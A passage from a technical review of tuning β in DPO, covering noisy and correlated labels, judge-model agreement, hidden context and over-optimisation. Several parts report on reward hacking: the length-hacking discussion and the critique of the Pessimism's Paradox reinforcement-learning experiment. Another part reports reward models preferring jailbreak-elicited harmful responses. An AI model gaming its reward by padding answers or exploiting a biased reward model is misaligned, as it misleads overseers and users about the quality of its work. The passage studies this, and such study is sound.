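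The table shows results for λ = 0.1, τ = 1, η = 0.2 and unlimited labels. The last column gives the β that would restore the ideal margin.

| Reward gap | Ideal h | h reached at β = 0.1 | β needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.7 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 20 | 9.9 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 40 | 13.2 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 80 | 13.9 | 0.017 |

Every entry in the last column is below 0.1, so β should move in the same direction as for a larger noise scale. How far it should move depends on the gap, so no single β suits all four pairs. At β = 0.033, the pair with a gap of 4 is right, but the pair with a gap of 1 reaches h = 17 instead of 10. The remedy for flips is to change the likelihood, which a later section covers. One variant, conservative DPO, assumes a flip rate in advance. According to the gradient Kruzhilov lists for it, each pair's pull is zero exactly at the ceiling, even if the pair has only one label.

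Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) report results consistent with this in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, a separate paper by much the same team as *β-DPO*. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and swapped the labels of randomly chosen pairs. With 10% or 30% of labels swapped, the model moved away from the reference model more slowly over one epoch. With 40% swapped, performance dropped sharply, and lowering β did not restore it to the level reached with clean data. Lowering β can rescale the margin, but it cannot recover the information lost to swapped labels. At a 40% flip rate, a label on a close pair carries (1 − 0.8)² = 4% of the Fisher information of a clean one, so the same precision takes 25 times as many labels.

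The same paper also finds that the best β falls as more poor responses are added to the data used earlier to fine-tune the reference model. The experiments didn't change the preference pairs, so this result doesn't add support for a lower β with noisy labels. When all of the fine-tuning data for the film reviews was of low quality, β = 0.01 did better than 0.1. On a dialogue dataset, the best β fell steadily as the share of rejected responses in the fine-tuning data rose. There is less reason to stay close to a bad reference model, so these results are a reason to weaken the penalty for all pairs, whatever the quality of their labels.

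### The shrinkage argument for a higher β

Statistics offers what looks like a strong argument for moving β the other way. When data are noisy, an estimate should stay closer to what we believed beforehand, and the reference model plays the part of that prior belief. Ridge regression makes the argument exact. Suppose we measure an unknown quantity θ n times with noise variance v, and θ itself comes from a distribution with mean zero and variance s². Ridge regression chooses the θ that minimises

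Σ(yᵢ − θ)² + kθ²,

which gives the estimate Σyᵢ/(n + k). Its expected squared error is (nv + k²s²)/(n + k)², and this is lowest at

k = v/s²,

the noise variance divided by the prior variance. With one measurement and s² = 1, the best estimate is half the measured value when v = 1 and a fifth of it when v = 4. If β in DPO were like k, noisier labels would call for a larger β.

The comparison breaks down once we write the likelihood with its proper weights. Dividing the ridge objective by 2v, with k at its best value, gives

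Σ(yᵢ − θ)²/(2v) + θ²/(2s²).

The noise now appears only in the weight on the data, not in the penalty's coefficient. If each measurement has its own variance vᵢ, its weight is 1/vᵢ, so noisier measurements move the estimate less while the penalty stays the same.

The DPO loss with β = λ/τ does the same. Doubling a pair's noise scale τ halves its β. At h = 0, this halves the pull and divides the curvature of the loss, β²/4, by four. The curvature plays the role of 1/v, which also falls by a factor of four when the noise scale doubles. Lowering β for a noisy pair therefore gives its label less weight, as the shrinkage argument requires.

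Dividing the loss by β can accidentally undo part of this weighting. Kruzhilov proposes this division to stop β from affecting the size of updates, and it makes the pull σ(−βh). With one β for all pairs, the division leaves the solution unchanged. But if each pair has its own β and the code divides each loss by it, every pair starts with the same pull again. This restores part of the influence that the lower β had removed from noisy labels.

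The other difference from ridge regression is that β in DPO does not multiply a penalty in the loss. In ridge regression, the penalty kθ² pulls the estimate towards zero even when there is only one measurement. The DPO loss has no such term, as Kruzhilov notes, so the loss on a single label always falls as h grows.

Suppose the loss for a pair with one label is −log σ(βh) + 0.0025h², where the second term penalises large h. The minimum lies at h ≈ 6.7 for β = 0.1 and at h ≈ 4.4 for β = 0.05, so lowering β on a noisy pair keeps the model closer to the reference model in this setting. With many labels per pair, the data outweigh the penalty, and lowering β instead raises h towards its calibrated value. The calibration and shrinkage arguments therefore both support a lower β, as long as something other than β keeps the model close to the reference model.

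In ordinary DPO, only conflicting labels and the end of training limit how far the model moves. If a model trains for a long time on pairs with one label each, it may memorise them, and then a lower β does harm. With Kruzhilov's threshold of 0.0006, the stopping margin is 88 at β = 0.05, 51 at β = 0.1 and 21 at β = 0.3. With a low β, a doubtful label affects the model weakly at first but for longer, and if the label is wrong, the model ends up further in the wrong direction. Raising β on such pairs limits the damage but strengthens the early updates, whereas stopping sooner limits it without strengthening them.

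An experiment in *β-DPO* points to the same mechanism. Wu and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters for one epoch on a dialogue dataset. They then made an easier version of the data by replacing each rejected response with one from a small fine-tuned model. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. On the easier pairs, raising β improved the win rate. Wu and colleagues describe the original pairs as the better data because their responses are close and therefore informative, and conclude that β should be low when the data are good.

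This result also means that the low β suited the less reliable labels, those that people would dispute more often. Saturation is a more likely explanation than calibration, since closeness alone is no reason to change β. In the easier version, nearly every label favours the same kind of response, so few opposite labels limit h, and a low β lets the model go too far. Wu and colleagues also attribute the poor results at low β on these pairs to overfitting. The replacement changed the rejected responses as well as the reliability of the labels, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

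### Why loss weights cannot replace a per-pair β

If lowering β on a noisy pair mostly reduces its influence, a simpler method would be to keep one β and multiply that pair's loss by a small weight. He and colleagues prove that the two are not equivalent. Let pair i have its own coefficient βᵢ, and compare it with a pair that has a shared coefficient b and a fixed weight wᵢ. For the two to train identically, their pulls must match at every margin:

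βᵢ · σ(−βᵢh) = wᵢ · b · σ(−bh).

At h = 0 both logistic factors are 1/2, so wᵢ must equal βᵢ/b. At any other h, the equation then requires σ(−βᵢh) = σ(−bh), which is true only if βᵢ = b. A fixed weight can therefore match a different β at the start of training but not afterwards.

With βᵢ = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the weight needed at each margin is 3/(1 − u + u²), where u is again e^(h/10). It falls from 3 at h = 0 to 1 at h = 6.9, 0.53 at h = 10 and 0.06 at h = 20. A fixed weight of 3 would be right at the first step but almost six times too strong at h = 10.

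He and colleagues assume that the margins take three distinct nonzero values. Two would not be enough because, in the formula, the required weight rises from 3 to 4 and then falls towards zero as h increases from large negative values, so it can be the same at two margins but not at three. The proof also moves from the summed gradient to individual pairs, which is valid only if the gradients of the pairs' margins are linearly independent, a condition the paper doesn't state. This condition is plausible for a model with far more parameters than pairs, although similar pairs may come close to violating it.

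Changing β differs most from weighting the loss in long training runs. In a short run, varying β is close to weighting each pair's loss by βᵢ/b. In a long run with many labels per pair and a model that can fit each pair separately, changing β changes the final margin but weighting does not, because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. Weights affect the final margins only when the model can't fit all the pairs at once and has to compromise between them.

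### The direction under different assumptions

Whether a run counts as short or long depends on the margins it reaches, which a developer can check by looking at βh on the doubtful pairs. Lowering β weakens a pair's current pull if βh is below 1.28 and strengthens it if βh is above 1.28. In Kruzhilov's sweep, the median held-out pair had βh ≈ 1.0 at β = 0.04 and βh ≈ 1.4 at β = 0.075. These runs used SGD for six epochs, and other settings will differ, but runs with ordinary values of β may well end near the point where the effect of lowering β changes sign.

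In the table, labels on many similar pairs can stand in for repeated labels on one pair.

| Kind of noise | Labels per pair | Training | β for the noisier pairs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger noise scale | Many | To convergence | Lower, in proportion to 1/τ | Restores the ideal margin Δ/λ |
| Larger noise scale | One | Short | Lower | Doubtful labels pull less |
| Flips | Many | To convergence | Lower, by an amount that depends on the gap | Partly offsets the ceiling on h |
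| Flips, more common in a known group of pairs | One | Short | Lower for that group | Wrong labels pull less |
| Larger noise scale or flips | One | Long enough to memorise labels | Higher, unless training can stop earlier | The pull ends at a smaller h |
| Close responses, same noise scale | Many | To convergence | Unchanged | A fixed β already gives a small h |

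## When label errors are not independent

Pooling labels recovers the reward gap only if their errors cancel, which requires the errors to be independent. The Bradley-Terry model and the earlier advice on β assume independence in four places: between the two responses of a pair, across a larger set of responses, from one label to the next, and between the errors and the content of the responses. Each assumption can fail on its own. Collecting more labels fixes some of these failures, but changing β fixes very few.

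### Errors on the two responses of a pair

The Bradley-Terry derivation gives each response its own independent error, but two responses to one prompt often share most of their content. Suppose two proofs differ only in the last line. A labeller who misunderstands the opening step misjudges both proofs by the same amount, so the mistake cancels when the two are compared.

The effect is easiest to calculate with Gaussian errors. If each error has variance 1 and the two have correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ). With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

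P(better response wins) = Φ(Δ / √(2(1 − ρ))).

At a reward gap of 0.5, the better response wins 64% of the time if the errors are uncorrelated, 69% at a correlation of 0.5 and 87% at 0.9. Correlation effectively multiplies the noise scale τ by √(1 − ρ), or about 0.32 at ρ = 0.9. Similar responses can therefore be much easier to compare than a Bradley-Terry model with a single τ implies.

With a fixed β, the similar pair gets about three times the margin of a dissimilar pair with the same reward gap. To be calibrated, β would have to be about three times higher on the similar pair. A rule that lowers β whenever two responses look alike, on the assumption that such labels are doubtful, would change β in the wrong direction here.

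The share of wins on one pair depends only on the ratio of Δ to √(2(1 − ρ)), so we can't work out the correlation ρ from it. If a dozen labellers each score both responses on different occasions, the correlation between the two sets of scores estimates ρ. A lenient labeller raises both scores, and this should count towards ρ because it cancels when the labeller compares the responses. The estimate is rough, since people may make different mistakes when they see the responses side by side.

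### Errors across a set of responses

If Gumbel errors are independent across a set of responses, labellers choose each response with probability proportional to e^(r/τ). The ratio between the probabilities of any two responses is then e^((r₁ − r₂)/τ), whatever other responses are in the set. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) retells the standard counterexample to independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Debreu introduced in 1960. Half of all passengers prefer red buses to blue ones, and half prefer company A's red buses to company B's. If all three buses are available, the rule gives each a third of the passengers, so two-thirds ride in a red bus. But half the passengers still prefer blue, so the blue bus should keep its half. The rule fails because a passenger who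 likes one red bus also likes the other.

Correlated errors can go undetected in pairwise comparisons. Suppose two of three responses are nearly identical, all three have equal quality, and their errors are Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.9 between the similar two. Every pairwise comparison is then 50–50, as it would be with independent errors. But if labellers pick the best of the three, they choose the different one 45% of the time and each of the others 27.5% of the time. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian errors and three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of average quality and correlation produce the same pairwise probabilities, while best-of-three choices determine both.

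Their bound on how many best-of-three labels are enough is too loose to use for planning. It contains a factor of γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three responses. Three responses have six possible orderings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The number of labels actually needed may be far lower.

#### Testing whether log-odds add up

Pairwise labels are still enough to test one consequence of the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the model holds exactly when each response can be given a positive weight so that the odds on every compared pair equal the ratio of the two weights. Odds therefore multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds of A over C must be (7/3)² ≈ 5.4,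 or a probability of about 84%.

This condition is demanding. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) counts n(n − 1)/2 free probabilities in a full table of comparisons among n responses, against n − 1 free parameters in the model. Four responses to one prompt give six probabilities, and the model has only three parameters to fit them. The model cannot represent a cycle in which each option beats the next, as in rock–paper–scissors.

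Correlated errors can badly violate the condition that log-odds add. Suppose A, B and C have true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and A and B are nearly identical, with errors correlated at 0.9. A then beats B 87% of the time, and B beats C 64% of the time. Adding the log-odds predicts that A beats C 92% of the time, but the true figure is 76%.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels on these three pairs gives a gap of 1.35 between A and B and 0.26 between B and C, although the true gaps are equal. Without the comparison of A with C, the fitted gaps become 1.9 and 0.57. Unlimited labels would not change either result. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit minimises the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's, weighted by how often each pair appears. When the model is wrong, the learned rewards therefore depend on which pairs the developers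 chose to compare.

Testing additivity on a single set of three responses takes a lot of labels. If A in fact beats C 75% of the time and not 84%, about 170 labels on each of the three pairs are needed for a difference of two standard errors. A cheaper test pools many prompts with one label per pair:

1. Take three responses to each prompt and rank them by some feature, such as length.
2. Have a different person label each of the three pairs.
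3. Count the cycles in each direction: short beats medium, medium beats long and long beats short, or the reverse.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, cycles are equally likely to run in either direction for every prompt, because log-odds are additive and so the product of the three probabilities is the same both ways round the triangle. With the 70%, 70% and 75% from the previous example, 64% of the cycles would run in one direction, and 250 prompts would give a difference of about two standard errors. Most public datasets have only one pair per prompt, so a team would have to collect these labels itself.

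A failed test doesn't identify the cause, because correlated errors, a noise scale that varies between pairs, label flips and differences between people all break additivity. Passing the test doesn't prove that errors are independent either, since the responses in the example with three equally good responses and correlated errors pass perfectly.

### Labels that share a labeller, a prompt or a judge

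A labeller who dislikes bullet points will mark them down in every pair. The errors on that person's labels are correlated, and the dataset contains less information than its size suggests. For groups of m labels whose errors have correlation ρ within a group and none between groups, the survey statistician Kish gave the effective sample size as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose 200 people each label 50 pairs, and labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The 10,000 labels then carry about as much information as 10,000/(1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 1,700 independent ones. More labels from the same people would add little, because the effective number cannot exceed 200/0.1 = 2,000. Spreading the same 10,000 labels over 400 people raises the effective number to about 2,900.

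The formula applies to averages over the whole dataset, such as the error rate or how strongly labels favour longer answers. The loss is smaller for quantities where each labeller's habits cancel out.

Sharing a prompt also makes label errors dependent. When a labeller ranks four responses and the team turns the ranking into six pairs, misjudging one response can make three of the six labels wrong.

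Similar pairs with the opposite label are one of the few things that limit how strongly DPO fits a label, and shared errors remove that limit. If one person or one judge model labelled all the similar pairs, those opposite labels are missing and the model learns the labeller's habit as though it were a reliable preference. A validation set from the same labellers will not reveal the problem, because a model that has learned their habits scores well on it. The held-out pairs need different labellers and different prompts.

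Measuring the correlation requires labeller identities and a sample of pairs with trusted answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a shuffling test to separate shared habits from shared difficulty. The test sorts items by difficulty, shuffles each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, and recomputes the correlation. Any correlation above the shuffled value comes from something other than difficulty, to the extent that the difficulty measure is accurate.

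#### Shared errors among judge models

Many teams now label pairs with several language models and keep those on which the models agree. Kohli cites a 2025 comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. That figure doesn't apply to preference pairs, which have only one wrong answer, but two papers from 2026 have measured the correlation between models' errors on pairs.

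Kohli tested nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly on language-inference questions, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. The nine judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones on these questions, and 2.0 on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on 400 RewardBench pairs. The table gives both studies' RewardBench results.

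| Judges | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models (Hossain) | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain) | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain) | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |

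The effective number of judges measures how much the votes add to one another, not how accurate each vote is. The three strongest models have the lowest effective number and the highest accuracy. In Kohli's panel, the best single judge, at 95.5%, beat the majority vote.

Agreement between strong judges is weak evidence that a label is correct. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges were each wrong on about 8% of pairs. If their errors were independent, two of them would both be wrong on 0.6% of pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that they made the same error 7.7 times as often as that, or on about 5% of pairs. A second judge would therefore miss more than half of the first one's mistakes.

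Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between the Gemini models. In Kohli's main dataset, the three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

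Some of the frontier correlation may come from mistakes in the reference answers. When the reference is wrong, every judge who answers correctly is marked wrong on the same pair. Suppose three judges are each right 95% of the time, independently, and 4% of the reference answers are wrong. Their measured accuracy would be about 91% and their measured error correlation about 0.40, close to the Gemini result. Under the same assumption, the correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one would be about 0.09, and Hossain and colleagues measured 0.07. They found that random flips in the reference changed their estimate little, but they tested this on open-weight judges with an average accuracy of 63%, for whom reference errors matter much less. Before discounting a panel's votes, a team should read the pairs that all the judges were marked wrong on.

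Better voting rules recover little of the lost information. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and estimating each judge's error pattern from the votes. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Hossain and colleagues designed filters that discount redundant agreement, and a selector that uses a small trusted sample to choose a voting rule. On eight outside datasets, all about factual accuracy, the selector chose plain majority voting every time.

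Treating votes as independent also makes evaluation results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the reference-preferred responses beat the rejected ones. In one RewardBench category, the difference was significant in 79% of samples when the test counted all 1,000 votes separately, but in only 52% when it counted each pair once. In two other categories, the two tests almost never disagreed. Counting each pair once takes no extra work and is the safer default.

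### Errors that depend on content

The failures so far distort how much evidence the labels contain. A liking for long or flattering answers also distorts which answer the evidence favours. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by a reward gap of 0.4, but labellers unknowingly overrate the long answer by 1. With τ = 1, the short answer should win 60% of the time, but it wins σ(0.4 − 1) ≈ 35%. A hundred labels would estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points, and 10,000 labels to within half a point. The estimate still converges on 35% because the error is a bias, meaning that it remains in the average however many labels are collected.

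The additivity test cannot detect this bias. The bonus for length depends on only one response, so the labels fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with a reward equal to quality plus the bonus. To detect the bias, a team needs evidence from outside the labels. It can pad a response with sentences that add nothing, or open it with a compliment, and ask labellers to compare it with the original. An unbiased labeller would choose the altered version no more than half the time. Researchers can also carefully label a few hundred ordinary pairs, and the team can check whether their disagreements with the labellers rise with the difference in length.

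A larger β weakens the effect of the bias but does not correct it. The labels imply a reward gap of −0.6 for the short answer, so by the closed-form solution, training divides the odds of the better answer by about 400 at β = 0.1 and by 3.3 at β = 0.5. Raising β brings the odds back towards the reference model's, but no value of β makes the model favour the better answer. Raising β also shrinks everything the model has correctly learned by the same proportion. Raheja and Pochhi attribute length hacking, in which a model earns reward by padding its answers, to a biased reward combined with too weak a penalty, and β acts only on the penalty. Correcting the bias requires changing the labels or the likelihood, as FA-DPO does for flip rates that vary with the pair.

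### Labellers who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions they received.

Their example is a chatbot that helps students with university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users who find it a slight nuisance, and 20 to the other 20%. On average, including it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. But the labels record only which answer each user preferred, and 80% of them favour the answer without the grant. The fitted reward gap is log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4. Full training divides the odds of the answer that mentions the grant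 by 16 at β = 0.5, and by about a million at β = 0.1.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one drawn at random. The result assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly and a reward function that can take any shape. The ranking follows because, apart from a small regularisation term, the best fit makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its recorded number. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted wins against every opponent, so the response with more wins must have the higher reward.

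Borda count can reject a response that a majority prefers to every other. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the failures that preference learning inherits from the voting rule. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but everyone prefers B to C. B's average win rate is therefore 70% and A's is 60%, so B gets the highest reward. A would have won if the dataset had never included C, so when preferences are mixed, an irrelevant alternative can change which response the model learns to prefer.

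Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by average utility if the deviations from that average are independent and identically distributed across responses and their distribution meets a mild condition. Without the assumption of independent and identically distributed deviations, no algorithm that sees only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. Borda count isn't always a worse rule than average utility, because a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else in an average.

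One way to detect hidden context is to train a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response, then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, labellers judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in another. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness part, 0.77 on the harmlessness part and 0.53 on the two combined. The drop shows that the difference in instructions affected the labels. A low r² on its own is harder to interpret, because careless labelling also widens the distributions.

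The mixture also affected behaviour. The researchers gave reward models pairs made of a safe response and a harmful one elicited by a jailbreak prompt. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response in 52% of pairs when trained on the helpfulness labels, 4% when trained on the harmlessness labels, and 25% when trained on both. In the better of the two versions, scoring each response by the low end of its distribution instead of plain scoring cut the rate from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. That is about half the rate of the standard model trained on both sets of labels.

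#### Why pairwise labels cannot identify the types

It would be natural to sort labellers into types and train for each. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that this is impossible from one pairwise label per person, however many people take part. Suppose half the population has a reward gap of d on some pair and the other half has −d. The share choosing the first response is

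½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½,

because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). This holds for every pair and every d, so two groups with opposite tastes produce the same data as a population that doesn't care.

Choices among three responses can distinguish people with opposing tastes from people who are indifferent. For example, if each step from short to medium to long adds 2 to the reward for half the people and subtracts 2 for the rest, about 12% choose the medium response and 44% choose each extreme. Indifferent people would choose each response a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem from econometrics showing that three-way choices identify the whole distribution of tastes, provided that rewards are linear in known features and the responses vary enough. MixDPO models a narrower difference between people. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it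 as averaging choice probabilities over a learned distribution of sensitivities.

Knowing which labels came from the same person also helps. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that standard estimators cannot recover the variance of reward gaps across people from anonymous labels, but that two labels per person are enough. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this idea into a simple test in which some people answer the same question twice. The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which people contradict themselves, equals twice the variance of p across people, where p is a person's probability of choosing the first response.

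If the labels on a pair split evenly because everyone is choosing at random, two people disagree 50% of the time and one person's two answers also differ 50% of the time, so the difference between the two rates is zero. If they split evenly because there are two camps whose members choose their own side 90% of the time, two people still disagree 50% of the time, but one person's two answers differ only 18% of the time, a difference of 32 percentage points. With 500 repeated questions and 500 pairs labelled by two people, the average difference over a dataset would have a standard error of about 3 points. People who remember their first answer will look too consistent, so the repeats should come days apart.

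A third possible cause of an even split is that people see no difference but the form requires them to choose. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "no preference" option can distinguish this from coin-tossing, while repeats can't. Their experiments use only synthetic data, so it is unknown how well the test works with real labellers.

The right β depends on whether disagreement comes from noise or from real differences in preference. In the previous section's pair, 60% of people prefer one response. Suppose that each side sees a reward gap of 4 in its own favour. With λ = 0.1, a developer who attributes the disagreement to a noise scale of 10 would set β = 0.01 and get a margin of 40 in the majority's favour, which treats the minority's preferences as mistakes. The average gap across the two camps is only 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8, so the margin should be 8, a fifth of what the developer gets.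 A fixed β of 0.1 would have given a margin of about 4.

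## Tuning a fixed β and setting the test for a varying one

A fixed β takes no extra work to compute, so varying β is worthwhile only if it beats the best fixed value. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduces a method related to DPO but without a reference model, warns that earlier papers may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines.

### Sweeping β

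For their DPO baseline, Meng and colleagues tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and searched four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. They fixed the batch size at 128 and trained for one epoch, based on preliminary runs. Lee and colleagues, who reused this setup, report that the best β was 0.01. That is the lowest value in the sweep, so a lower one might have done better. A sweep is complete only when it includes worse values both below and above the best β.

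The β values to try should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because the optimal model depends on reward divided by β. A reasonable starting set is 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. The reference model, the pairs and their order, the number of epochs, the batch size, the decoding temperature and the judge should stay the same across runs. Keeping the data order fixed removes one source of random variation between them.

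The learning rate should also stay fixed within a sweep, but a sweep at a single learning rate favours the β that suits that rate. The team should repeat the sweep at two other learning rates, for a total of 15 runs. Lee and colleagues needed less than two hours on 16 A100 GPUs for each run with a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so 15 such runs would take less than 480 GPU-hours.

Saving a checkpoint every fifth of an epoch shows whether the model peaked early. If it did, the team should train a shorter run with its own learning-rate schedule, because the learning rate at an intermediate checkpoint has not yet decayed. The prompts used to choose β should not appear in the final benchmark.

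Plots should show each score against both β and the KL divergence that the run reached. The same β can take different models to very different distances from the reference model, and a method that varies β has no single value to plot. If its score lies on the score-versus-KL curve for fixed values of β, the method has only changed how far the model moved, which another fixed β could also do. If the score lies above that curve, the method scores higher than a fixed β would at the same distance.

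Lee and colleagues used such a plot to examine TR-DPO, which regularly updates the reference model during training. On a dialogue dataset, with β from 0.01 to 0.5, TR-DPO moved the model further than ordinary DPO and scored lower than their own method at the same KL divergence. A plot against β alone would not have shown the extra distance.

The divergence is best measured on responses that the trained model generates for held-out prompts. Published values are often not comparable. Meng and colleagues measured theirs on the chosen responses in a held-out set, and Lee and colleagues partly used the reverse divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π).

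### How performance depends on a fixed β

Lowering β usually helps at first and then does harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate against the dataset's own summaries rose and then fell. At low values of β, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often peaked after a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and declined almost immediately. IPO was less prone to decline than the other two methods.

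This pattern is called over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues fitted it with a formula from earlier work on separate reward models. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and constants a and b,

score = d(a − b log d).

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d⋆ = e^(a/b − 1). If the score stands for the gain over the reference model, the share of the best gain kept at any other distance is (d/d⋆)(1 − log(d/d⋆)). A model at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence keeps 85% of the gain, and one at four times the ideal keeps 61%, so going too far loses more of the gain than stopping short by the same factor. A quadratic in d fitted the data about as well, and under it the loss from going too far is even larger.

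The formula also suggests how finely to space the β values in a sweep. Between β = 0.3 and β = 0.01 in Kruzhilov's experiment, each threefold cut in β multiplied the KL divergence by about 3.6. At that rate, a sweep with threefold steps would include a β whose divergence is within a factor of 1.9 of the ideal, and using it would lose at most about 6% of the gain.

Newer models do not always reach the point of decline. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Meng and colleagues found that lower values of β could improve the length-controlled win rate despite the higher KL divergence. They suspect a weak reference model was the cause. Lee and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at intervals through one epoch, starting from β = 0.01, and its score and KL divergence rose together. Their method adjusted β slightly during these runs, so the results are only indirect evidence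 about a fixed β. A team therefore can't assume that its model will peak where the Pythia models did.

The usual training statistics do not show where the peak is either. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no correlation between the win rate and how accurately the implicit reward ranked the pairs, and the loss predicted win rate no better. The probability of the chosen responses fell while the model was improving and kept falling after the model began to get worse. Finding the best β therefore requires generating responses and judging them.

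### Whether a higher β is safer

Over-optimisation is the main reason to think that a higher β is safer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows the same rise and fall with separate reward models. Raising β does help a model that is past its peak. But Rafailov and colleagues also found that response length explained more of the variation in the implicit reward when the KL divergence was small. When a model can change only a little, much of that change may be in simple features such as length.

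Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, go further and argue that a high β makes later training riskier. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at β = 0.31, 1 and 2.38. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. To measure reward hacking, in which reward rises without a matching rise in quality, they divided reward and accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences over the run. The total was 31 at β = 0.31, 43 at β = 1 and 146 at β = 2.38.

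These totals are unreliable because the formula divides by the starting accuracy. At β = 0.31, the difference fell as low as −3 million. The formula adds about 10⁻⁷ to the starting accuracy to avoid dividing by zero, so the first measured accuracy was most likely zero. A later accuracy of 36% would then give −3 million. Any later correct answer would have made the difference hugely negative, and the total ignores negative values. The lowest β may therefore have the smallest total only because its first batch contained no correct answers.

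The experiment has other weaknesses. Sahoo and colleagues also made the penalty during reinforcement learning proportional to β, so they changed two things at once. They report no repeated runs, and three totals in random order would rise with β one time in six, so their claim of p < 0.05 is wrong. They argue that a high β makes responses less varied, but the three DPO models had almost the same entropy, and the proof in their appendix shows that entropy rises with β. All three values of β were also well above the usual range. In Kruzhilov's sweep, a model trained at β = 0.3 hardly moved from its reference model.

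*Pessimism's Paradox* is therefore not a good reason to lower β. It also does not support the belief that a higher β is safer, because the safety of staying close to the reference model depends on how safe that model is.

### Two scores for the same baseline

Wu and colleagues report in *β-DPO* that ordinary DPO on Mistral-7B has a length-controlled win rate of 20.98% on AlpacaEval 2. Lee and colleagues list 26.8% for the same model and method, which they copied from *SimPO*. *β-DPO* and *SimPO* have four results in common.

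| Model and method | Wu and colleagues | Meng and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 20.98 | 26.8 | −5.8 |
| Mistral, SimPO | 28.50 | 32.1 | −3.6 |
| Llama 3, DPO | 40.44 | 40.3 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3, SimPO | 44.38 | 44.7 | −0.3 |

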